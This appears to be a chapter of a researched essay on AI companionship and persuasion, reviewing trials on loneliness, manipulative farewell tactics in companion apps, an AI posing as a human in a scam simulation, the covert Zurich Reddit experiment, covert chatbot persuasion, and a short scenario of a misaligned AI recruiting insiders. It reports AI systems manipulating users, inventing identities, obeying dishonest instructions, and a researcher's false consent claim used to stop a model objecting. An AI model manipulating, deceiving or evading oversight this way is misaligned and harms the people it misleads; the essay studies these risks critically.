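In an early trial of this kind, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

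People who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to spend, so a bad month may have led to more use rather than the other way round. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant had a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused these changes. They did assign topics at random, and people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent.

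Most participants did little more than they had to, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial is a poor guide to people who talk to a companion for hours.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard the AI tried to be a friend. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. They then pushed the model along it as it wrote:

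adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × relationship-seeking direction

At λ = 1 the model was very warm, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. In a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, each person talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first four rows are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

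| Outcome | Effect of warmth | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm AI |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm AI |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | No detectable effect |
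| Social health, including loneliness | 0.04 SD | No detectable effect |

Liking faded while attachment grew, and neither made people's lives detectably better or worse. Warm conversations improved people's mood immediately afterwards by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit also shrank.

At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, which also showed attachment. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the AI.

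Dependence is harder to measure. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Ratings drift by chance, so some of these people would have shown this pattern even if the AI had no effect on them. Comparing warm and cold versions of the AI is more informative, because chance should affect both groups equally. About 4 more people in every 100 showed the pattern with a warm AI than with a cold one. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, the difference was about 9 in 100.

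Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to λ = 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year. Developers may be moving towards the peak unintentionally, because they train models on people's first impressions, when warmth appeals most.

The trial's great strength is that its results don't depend on people who went looking for a companion. Such people are not rare, though. A third of the participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of that third had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

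### Does being remembered bring people closer?

If shared history helps build closeness, people should feel closer to a chatbot that remembers them than to one that starts afresh every day. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with 992 people, who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days getting relationship advice. One chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither.

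Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day with all three. The averages were statistically indistinguishable, at 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the profile and 4.16 with neither. Participants could tell that the first two had information about them, but felt no closer to them. Kirk and colleagues also gave some of their models a memory and found few effects, although memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend than a tool.

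Five days may be too short for memory to matter. Or perhaps shared history is valuable because friends have been through things together, and a record of what Nadia said on Tuesday is a poor substitute for having been there when she lost her job.

Memory did seem to affect how people behaved. As the week went on, participants disclosed a little more to the chatbot that remembered them, and they later accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a test. The researchers had not planned either analysis, so both findings need to be replicated. If they are, a chatbot that remembers people could learn more about them and gain some influence over them without making them feel closer to it.

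By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. With two of the three chatbots, they had also become less comfortable asking people. Every participant used a chatbot, so a week of answering questions about relationships might have had the same effect on its own. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) supports the more worrying explanation, that the chatbots caused the change. It covers five studies with 3,075 people, and one of the studies included a group that used no AI. People who talked to a flattering AI came to find human company more of an effort.

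### Loneliness

Trials have produced conflicting results on whether a chatbot that makes people feel close also makes them less lonely. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat to a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%.

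*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports the opposite. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reviews such studies, cites evidence that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The review also notes that the students in the Canadian trial had briefly met their human partners in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The first objection seems stronger, because memory had little effect on closeness in *Tailored to you*. A chatbot could also relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a term, much as the warm AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial improved people's mood but not their health.

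In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots affect people's social lives by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person, but their general wellbeing did not change. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who replied.

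Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, and 84% used it mainly to get things done. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A machine can apparently reduce human contact by being useful, even when people form no bond with it. However, the effects are small, and some participants may have made a special effort to see people because they knew which group they were in.

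Evidence on committed companion users is weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign people to become attached to a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more heavily tended to keep doing so. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

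All of these people had chosen to use the app, and nearly two thirds had dropped out of the study by the second survey. The link through reduced human contact was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues measured engagement, contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't show which came first. Someone may spend more time with a chatbot because they have just lost a friend.

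*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more for company. The reverse was less clear. Greater use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users who had few friends and turned to companions for support. Lonely people may therefore be the most likely to use AI companions but the least likely to be helped by them.

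### Is it a relationship?

People can have real feelings for an AI. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt sad to lose an AI they had not chosen and had used for a few minutes a day. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, some users reported something like grief. Among 331 people who were still using chatbots at Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 42% described theirs as a supportive companion and 4% as a romantic partner, though 41% called it a tool, either as well or instead.

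Whether this amounts to a relationship depends on what the machine can contribute. *Tool or Companion?* contrasts human empathy, which works within relationships where both people have bodies and feelings, with a chatbot's, which comes from learned patterns of language. On this view, a user's attachment to a chatbot is like a fan's attachment to a singer, which psychologists call parasocial because it is one-sided. The comparison isn't exact, since a chatbot, unlike the singer, replies to the user at any hour and can ask about events in their life.

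*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend entirely on what the recipient believes about its source. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it genuine, so people who dismiss an AI's empathy might still benefit from it. The example does show that care can help someone who doesn't recognise it. But the parent really cares, and will get up in the night and go without things for the child's sake, so the example doesn't show that the appearance of care is as good as care.

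I would say that a relationship, in the sense that friends have one, requires both sides to invest in it, and nobody has shown that a chatbot has anything to invest. A friend can also introduce Nadia to other people, need her help in turn, and risk losing her by telling her something she doesn't want to hear. A chatbot could be built to make introductions, but it would only imitate needing her help or risking the friendship. For now, it offers company, which some people badly want, but its owner can change it or switch it off.

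### Does a bond give influence?

When a machine tries to persuade someone, the only part of their bond that matters may be what the person feels. Companion apps are an obvious place to look for this kind of persuasion, because many earn more when people stay longer.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, the chatbot used emotional appeals to try to keep the user in 374 of 1,000 farewells, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would be hurt. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve wellbeing, never did this in 200 farewells, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

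The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting longer. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot then replied either politely or with one of five manipulative tactics. People who got the polite reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average. All five tactics kept people longer, and the most effective, which hinted that the chatbot had something more to say, kept them for 98 seconds.

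These tactics influenced people, but affection had little to do with it. The participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. They stayed because they were curious or, with the pushier tactics, annoyed. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. Many were being polite, and 75% of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them to prolong conversations might lose customers.

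A friendly manner doesn't reliably make an AI more persuasive either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people took advice from an assistant that argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario. Those who trusted it more were more likely to be persuaded. But neither warmth nor tailoring increased persuasion by increasing trust, and the most persuasive version was neutral and untailored. The experiment tested a few minutes of friendliness, however, rather than an established friendship.

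The closest thing to a test of friendship comes from research on fraud. In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks winning someone's affection by text message and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage with volunteers who thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged messages with a person and with an AI that pretended to be a person. The AI was built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conversations were friendly, not romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

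Volunteers trusted the AI more than their human partners, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the humans. They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. Some called it a good listener, and one found its company "almost addictive".

Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. The two partners recommended different apps, which could explain some of the six-person difference. The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training and did this as part of their jobs, while real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than handing over one's savings. The study shows that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week with people who don't suspect one. It is also the best evidence so far that a bond with a machine can lead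 to compliance, although the researchers didn't vary the bond separately. The volunteers may have complied because they trusted the AI, or because it asked more skilfully.

Criminals seem to think AI is good enough for part of the work of scamming people. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operation used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust. The bosses had not fully automated those jobs, mainly because forced labour was still cheaper. They gave the last stage, in which the victim hands over the money, to their most experienced people, and Gressel and colleagues expect that to continue even if machines take over the job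 of befriending victims.

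## What could a persuader do without human social limits?

Scam operations employ hundreds of people partly because one person can befriend only a few victims at a time. The argument's third premise is that a machine lacks many such limits and can therefore persuade better. The human limits that matter most are time, fatigue, memory, the number of people one can know, embarrassment, reputation, conscience, and slow learning from other people's conversations. Current AI is less bound by some of these limits than by others, and researchers have measured only a few of the resulting gains.

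### Time, energy and memory

AI's best-measured advantage is that it can write more, and faster, than people can. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write as briefly and slowly as elite debaters, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which makes each one cheaper but no more persuasive.

Fatigue probably makes a canvasser's fortieth conversation of the day worse than the first. A language model doesn't tire from one conversation to the next, though it can lose track of details in a very long one. The studies comparing models with human persuaders did not measure how fatigue affected the humans, so this advantage is only an inference. People can still tire of talking to a model, as they did with the warm AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

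A chatbot can keep a record of everything a user has told it, if its developer allows. Akbulut and colleagues found that this record did not make users feel closer to the chatbot, although they accepted slightly more of its suggestions.

People can keep up only a limited number of relationships, often put at about 150, but a chatbot can keep up millions because talking to one user doesn't leave it less time for others. Nobody has tested whether a machine can turn friendships into influence on that scale. The best evidence that even one such bond leads to compliance comes from an experiment that only 22 people completed.

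### Embarrassment, reputation and conscience

Many people hate asking a stranger for money, and hate asking again after a refusal even more. A chatbot has no such reluctance unless its developers train it to hold back. In the donation experiment, AI raised three times as much as professional canvassers, but they are used to asking, so embarrassment probably explains little of the gap. Embarrassment may matter more for volunteers who dread knocking on doors, but researchers have not isolated its effect.

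A salesperson who lies may lose customers for years, but the owner of an anonymous AI account can replace it within minutes. A famous chatbot does have a reputation, and losing it affects all of the chatbot's conversations at once, whereas one salesperson's disgrace leaves most of their rivals unharmed. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made it less persuasive.

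Conscience stops some people from lying for an employer. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions to cheat on someone else's behalf. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Someone who wants 10,000 lies told may therefore no longer need staff willing to tell them. However, the study measured obedience, so it doesn't show whether the machines' lies would be persuasive.

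### Learning from other people's conversations

The canvassers in the expert comparison had each held about 10,000 conversations over their careers. A chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day has as many in one day as a thousand of those canvassers had in their careers. Human canvassers can pass on tips, but most of what they learn stays with them.

A chatbot gets better at persuasion from its conversations only if its developer records which ones worked and trains on the results. The reward model in the levers study was trained this way. It produced a measurable gain, but a smaller one than might be expected, given that a chatbot can learn from a thousand careers' worth of conversations and a person from only one.

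### The price of a persuaded voter

Persuading people may still cost money even if a machine's time costs almost nothing. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran survey experiments with 10,417 people, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later.

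They then worked out the cost of achieving this outside a survey:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect

They tried three ways of finding people to talk to chatbots. One was Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The other two were advertisements on Meta's platforms, with and without an offer of $1 for a conversation. The table compares these with video advertisements on YouTube.

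| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Meta without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

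The AI cost about 5 cents per conversation. In the third row, the other $3.63 was spent on finding someone willing to talk. If a person paid $20 an hour held the same conversations, at ten minutes each, their wages would add $3.33 per conversation, and each persuaded voter would cost about $139 instead of $74. Using AI therefore saves nearly half the cost, but cheaper AI would save almost nothing more.

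Chen and colleagues later compared seven models and found that newer chatbots raised support for the same policy by about 20 points. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $31 and $47.

The comparison with advertising is less certain. In the cost study, Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in ordinary life, while chatbots keep all of it. They chose 1%, the lowest of twelve experts' guesses for advertisements, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate them. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertising from $100 to about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The estimates therefore don't establish that AI is cheaper. They also count people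 persuaded to support a policy, which is easier than winning a vote for a candidate.

It would also be hard to find enough people to talk to. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for a campaign to persuade 5,500 voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, the campaign would persuade about 57,000 people for roughly $4 million.

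### The Reddit experiment

Reaching people is much easier where they have asked to hear arguments. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method:

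1. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.
2. The models wrote 16 possible replies.
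3. Another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time. The difference between personalised and generic replies could easily be chance, so the researchers' searches of people's histories brought no measurable benefit.

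The comparison with humans is less reliable, because people chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. However, the generic replies also did better than 96% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. The researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because they had since been deleted. Counting all of these as failures would lower the overall success rate to about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. Everyone who posted had invited strangers to change their mind, so the result is a poor guide to how easily other people could be persuaded.

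The accounts could claim to be anyone. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 43% claimed a first-person identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. A person could also invent a life story, but might feel ashamed and would struggle to keep up dozens of them.

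The researchers didn't randomly assign these inventions, so the experiment did not test how much they helped. In the cost study, Chen and colleagues did vary whether a chatbot said it was a human participant or an AI, and found no difference in how persuasive it was. But claiming to be another participant is a much weaker claim than saying "this happened to me". A false identity may matter most because it gets an account into conversations that would exclude an AI. The Zurich researchers reported that nobody on the forum had suspected their accounts. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), fewer than 30% of participants recognised an AI member of their group.

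The experiment was a serious ethical failure. The researchers did not ask posters for consent, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators said that they would have refused permission, and that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the university's ethics committee to personalised ones without consulting it again. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. To keep the model from objecting to profiling users, the researchers falsely told it that the users had given informed consent, in an instruction that the article reproduces.

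The researchers defended the study by saying that the question was important, that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal, overlooking the damage to the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. The moderators had worked with other researchers before, so the team could at least have asked them. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

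### Who might use these advantages?

Fraudsters gain most from being able to hold conversations at little cost and discard identities easily. They need very few successes, because one victim's savings can pay for thousands of failed conversations. They gain less from a machine's lack of conscience, because conscience never much hindered the people who run scams, though it may have hindered their staff.

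Election campaigns gain less because they need to persuade many people, their names are on their messages, and a candidate may be held responsible if their chatbot lies. For an honest campaign, the main attraction is a chatbot that can discuss every policy without tiring, but the campaign must still pay to find people who want to talk to it.

A foreign state can hide behind false accounts and is hard to prosecute. AI could let it produce fluent messages in any language without employing many people who might later talk to journalists. Those messages would still have to compete for attention with everything else online.

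A company that steers its own chatbot doesn't have that problem, because people already come to the chatbot. If such a conversation costs 5 cents and has the lasting effect that the cost study assumed, persuading one voter would cost $1 instead of $48 to $74. That figure is too low for covert persuasion, since users mostly want help with other things and would become suspicious of a chatbot that kept returning to politics. The company would also risk its reputation and might break the law. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour.

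A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might not need public opinion at all. It could look for a few people with useful access, such as engineers or officials, and approach many of them until somebody helped. Suppose it approaches 200 people, each with a 1% chance of helping and a 2% chance of reporting it:

chance that at least one helps: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%
chance that at least one reports it: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

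More attempts increase the chances of both success and discovery. The AI's prospects would depend on whether anyone acted on reports of its attempts, and on whether it could find someone it could persuade early on. That requires predictions about individuals, which machines do least well.

### Is a slight advantage enough?

A persuader with millions of listeners may not need to be especially skilled. Suppose 10 million voters use a chatbot whose owner secretly tells it to favour one side in a referendum. In Velez and colleagues' trial, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point. The same shift among these voters would produce 100,000 extra votes, enough to decide a close referendum, though few users would notice any change in themselves.

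Small advantages can also compound when people pass messages on. If each recipient passes a message to one other person on average, its audience stays the same size in each round. If better wording raises the average to 1.1, the audience is almost seven times as large after 20 rounds.

People concerned about AI risk have for years discussed a scenario about "persuasion tools", which applies this reasoning to whole ideologies. In it, political and religious movements use AI to strengthen their members' loyalty and win converts. The largest movements have the most money and data, so they build the best tools and grow larger still. The world ends up with fewer, stronger ideologies and becomes worse at noticing and solving its problems, including the dangers of AI. This doesn't require a sudden leap in persuasive power. In the original version of the scenario, the decline is gradual and probably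 moderate, and the extreme version is considered unlikely but worth investigating.

Rival movements might partly cancel each other out, as opposing campaigns do. This argument is more convincing for an election between two rich parties than for a company that secretly controls a popular chatbot, because the company's rivals might not know there was anything to answer. Compounding is also limited, because a message eventually runs out of new people to reach and competitors can copy its wording.

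The evidence also makes it less likely that the movement with the most personal data would win. Personal information added little to AI's persuasiveness in the levers study and nothing measurable on Reddit. Data on which messages work seem more valuable, but a small movement can collect some with a survey.

People would probably defend themselves by learning to distrust clever arguments from strangers, but this could itself do some of the harm that the scenario predicts. If people ignore arguments and ask only whether the speaker belongs to their side, they become harder to manipulate but also harder to correct when they are wrong.

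### How human limits help persuasion

Some of the limits that a machine lacks are useful to human persuaders, because effort and risk are evidence of sincerity. Suppose the council considering a swimming pool serves a town where 100 residents care strongly about it and 900 barely care. If writing to the council takes an evening, perhaps 50 of the first group and 5 of the second will do it, so about 91% of the letters come from people who care strongly. If AI lets residents send an equally good letter with one click, and all 1,000 do so, that share falls to 10% and a councillor can learn much less from the letters.

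A machine also lacks a body. It can now speak and appear on a screen, but it can't stand on a doorstep in the rain, which shows a voter that the canvasser thinks the issue is important. It has no standing in a community, and its only shared history with people is a record of their conversations. When Nadia recommends the pool, her neighbours know that she swims, that she will pay the same taxes as they do, and that they can complain to her if the changing rooms are filthy.

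Accountability may be the most important social limit that a chatbot lacks. If a neighbour misleads people, they can refuse to trust her again, which gives her a reason to be honest. People can switch off a chatbot or sue its owner, but the chatbot has no social standing of its own to lose.

Debt collection provides evidence that this matters. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied phone calls to people who were late repaying loans and found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid slightly less of the original debt than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suggest that AI may be worse at getting people to make promises that feel binding. Today's models are more capable than those callers, but better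 wording may not make people feel guilty about breaking a promise to a machine.

A machine could get round some of these problems by persuading people who then persuade others. If a chatbot convinced Nadia that the town needed the pool, she could take its arguments to her neighbours, who could hold her responsible if the pool went over budget.

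## What limits AI persuasion outside experiments?

Before Nadia can take a chatbot's arguments to her neighbours, she has to talk to the chatbot and believe what she reads. Persuasion always takes these two steps. People must receive a message, which means coming across it and paying attention, and then they must accept it. The average effect on a population depends on both:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those people

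Suppose the town's chatbot raises support for the swimming pool by 5 points among residents who talk to it. Average support across all 2,000 residents rises by 5 points if they all talk to it, but by only 0.1 points if 40 do.

Hovland used similar reasoning in 1959 to explain why experiments on human persuasion often found large changes in people's attitudes, while surveys of the public found that ordinary campaigns changed very few. He argued that both findings could be right. People in an experiment have little choice about hearing the message, but outside it they mostly choose messages they already agree with. Experimenters also tended to pick issues on which people change their minds easily, and to measure the change soon afterwards. Surveys dealt with deeper commitments, such as party loyalty, over longer periods. Most experiments on AI persuasion differ from ordinary life in the same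 ways.

The two steps can also work against each other. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people who follow politics closely receive the most political messages but are also best able to resist them. If so, the people most likely to discuss an election with a chatbot are among the hardest to persuade.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In a trial of 3,160 people, Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument moved views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. They had tried to make covert persuasion easy. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and AI. Participants who already used AI could ask their usual chatbot for a summary of their preferences and give it to the new one, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2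 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers instructed the new chatbot to mention basic income in passing when there was an opening, at most once per conversation.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, which brought the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, that would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with this help, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. It would have had fewer chances to discuss other political subjects, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

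Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people whose chatbot argued its side at least once by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% partly because some mentions of basic income did not argue the chatbot's side.) Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect on the people reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.068 standard deviations

If the people the message reached had moved as far as those who had the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, more than five times what the researchers found. So the failure to reach everyone roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the message among those it did reach cut the remainder by about four fifths.

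| Type of persuasion | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert, averaged over the whole group | 0.034 |
| Covert, among people whose chatbot argued its side | 0.068 |
| The same, among people with an opening in the final 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Covert persuasion may have looked weaker partly because its effect had faded by the time it was measured (third row). The researchers questioned people minutes after the open conversation, but often weeks after a covert one. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect was about twice as large. But these people were not a random group, and the effect was still only two fifths as large as that of the open conversation.

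The covert messages were also short. A typical one devoted 54 words to basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. It also came in the middle of a discussion about something else. Repetition didn't make up for this. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would offer the most openings for persuasion. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up over time.

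The models could persuade people in a separate survey experiment with open conversations about basic income, where DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. Before the main trial, the researchers had also tested a subtle instruction by paying participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that took either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Subtle persuasion can therefore work when someone else makes sure that the conversation takes place.

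The estimate of 0.034 is uncertain, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.069. Covert persuasion may have had no effect, and it is very unlikely to have had more than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A determined company might get a larger effect by training its model to persuade instead of just giving it an instruction. The effect might also be smaller outside the experiment, because most political issues divide people more than basic income does, and most users, unlike the participants, are not paid to hold ten conversations a week.

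### The risk of being noticed

Participants who used the covert chatbot noticed something odd about it. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group rated theirs for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points) or to keep using it (by 0.14 points). These differences are small, equivalent to about one person in eight changing their rating by one point. But participants trusted the covert chatbot as much as the control group trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages.

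A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would find either easier to spot. The open conversation raised people's ratings of how hard the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the covert version. Open persuasion may also be less pleasant to read. Velez and colleagues had the models answer 437 real opening messages under each instruction, then scored the answers with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The covert answers scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

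In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, and the episode became international news.

### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can't rely on voters coming to them, so they have to get voters' attention first. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used AI to exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one candidate who did this, Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a strongly Republican district of West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

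A person usually writes and sends a campaign's first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* AI's skill in conversation therefore can't help get that first reply, the step at which campaigns lose almost everyone. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to CBS News, as cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026).

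Other figures are similar. Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people the group had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, the group told Wisconsin Public Radio for a 2026 report, *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot*. All of these numbers come from campaigns and their suppliers, who have little reason to understate them.

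To see what a response rate of 1.7% means for a campaign, take an imaginary one that texts a million voters. The other numbers here are only illustrative:

replies: 1,000,000 × 1.7% = 17,000
long conversations, if 15% of those who reply have one: 2,550
votes gained, if 5% of long conversations have a lasting effect: about 130

If every reply led to an equally effective conversation, the campaign would gain 850 votes, an overall effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point. An AI twice as persuasive would double that gain, but so would a first message that got twice as many replies.

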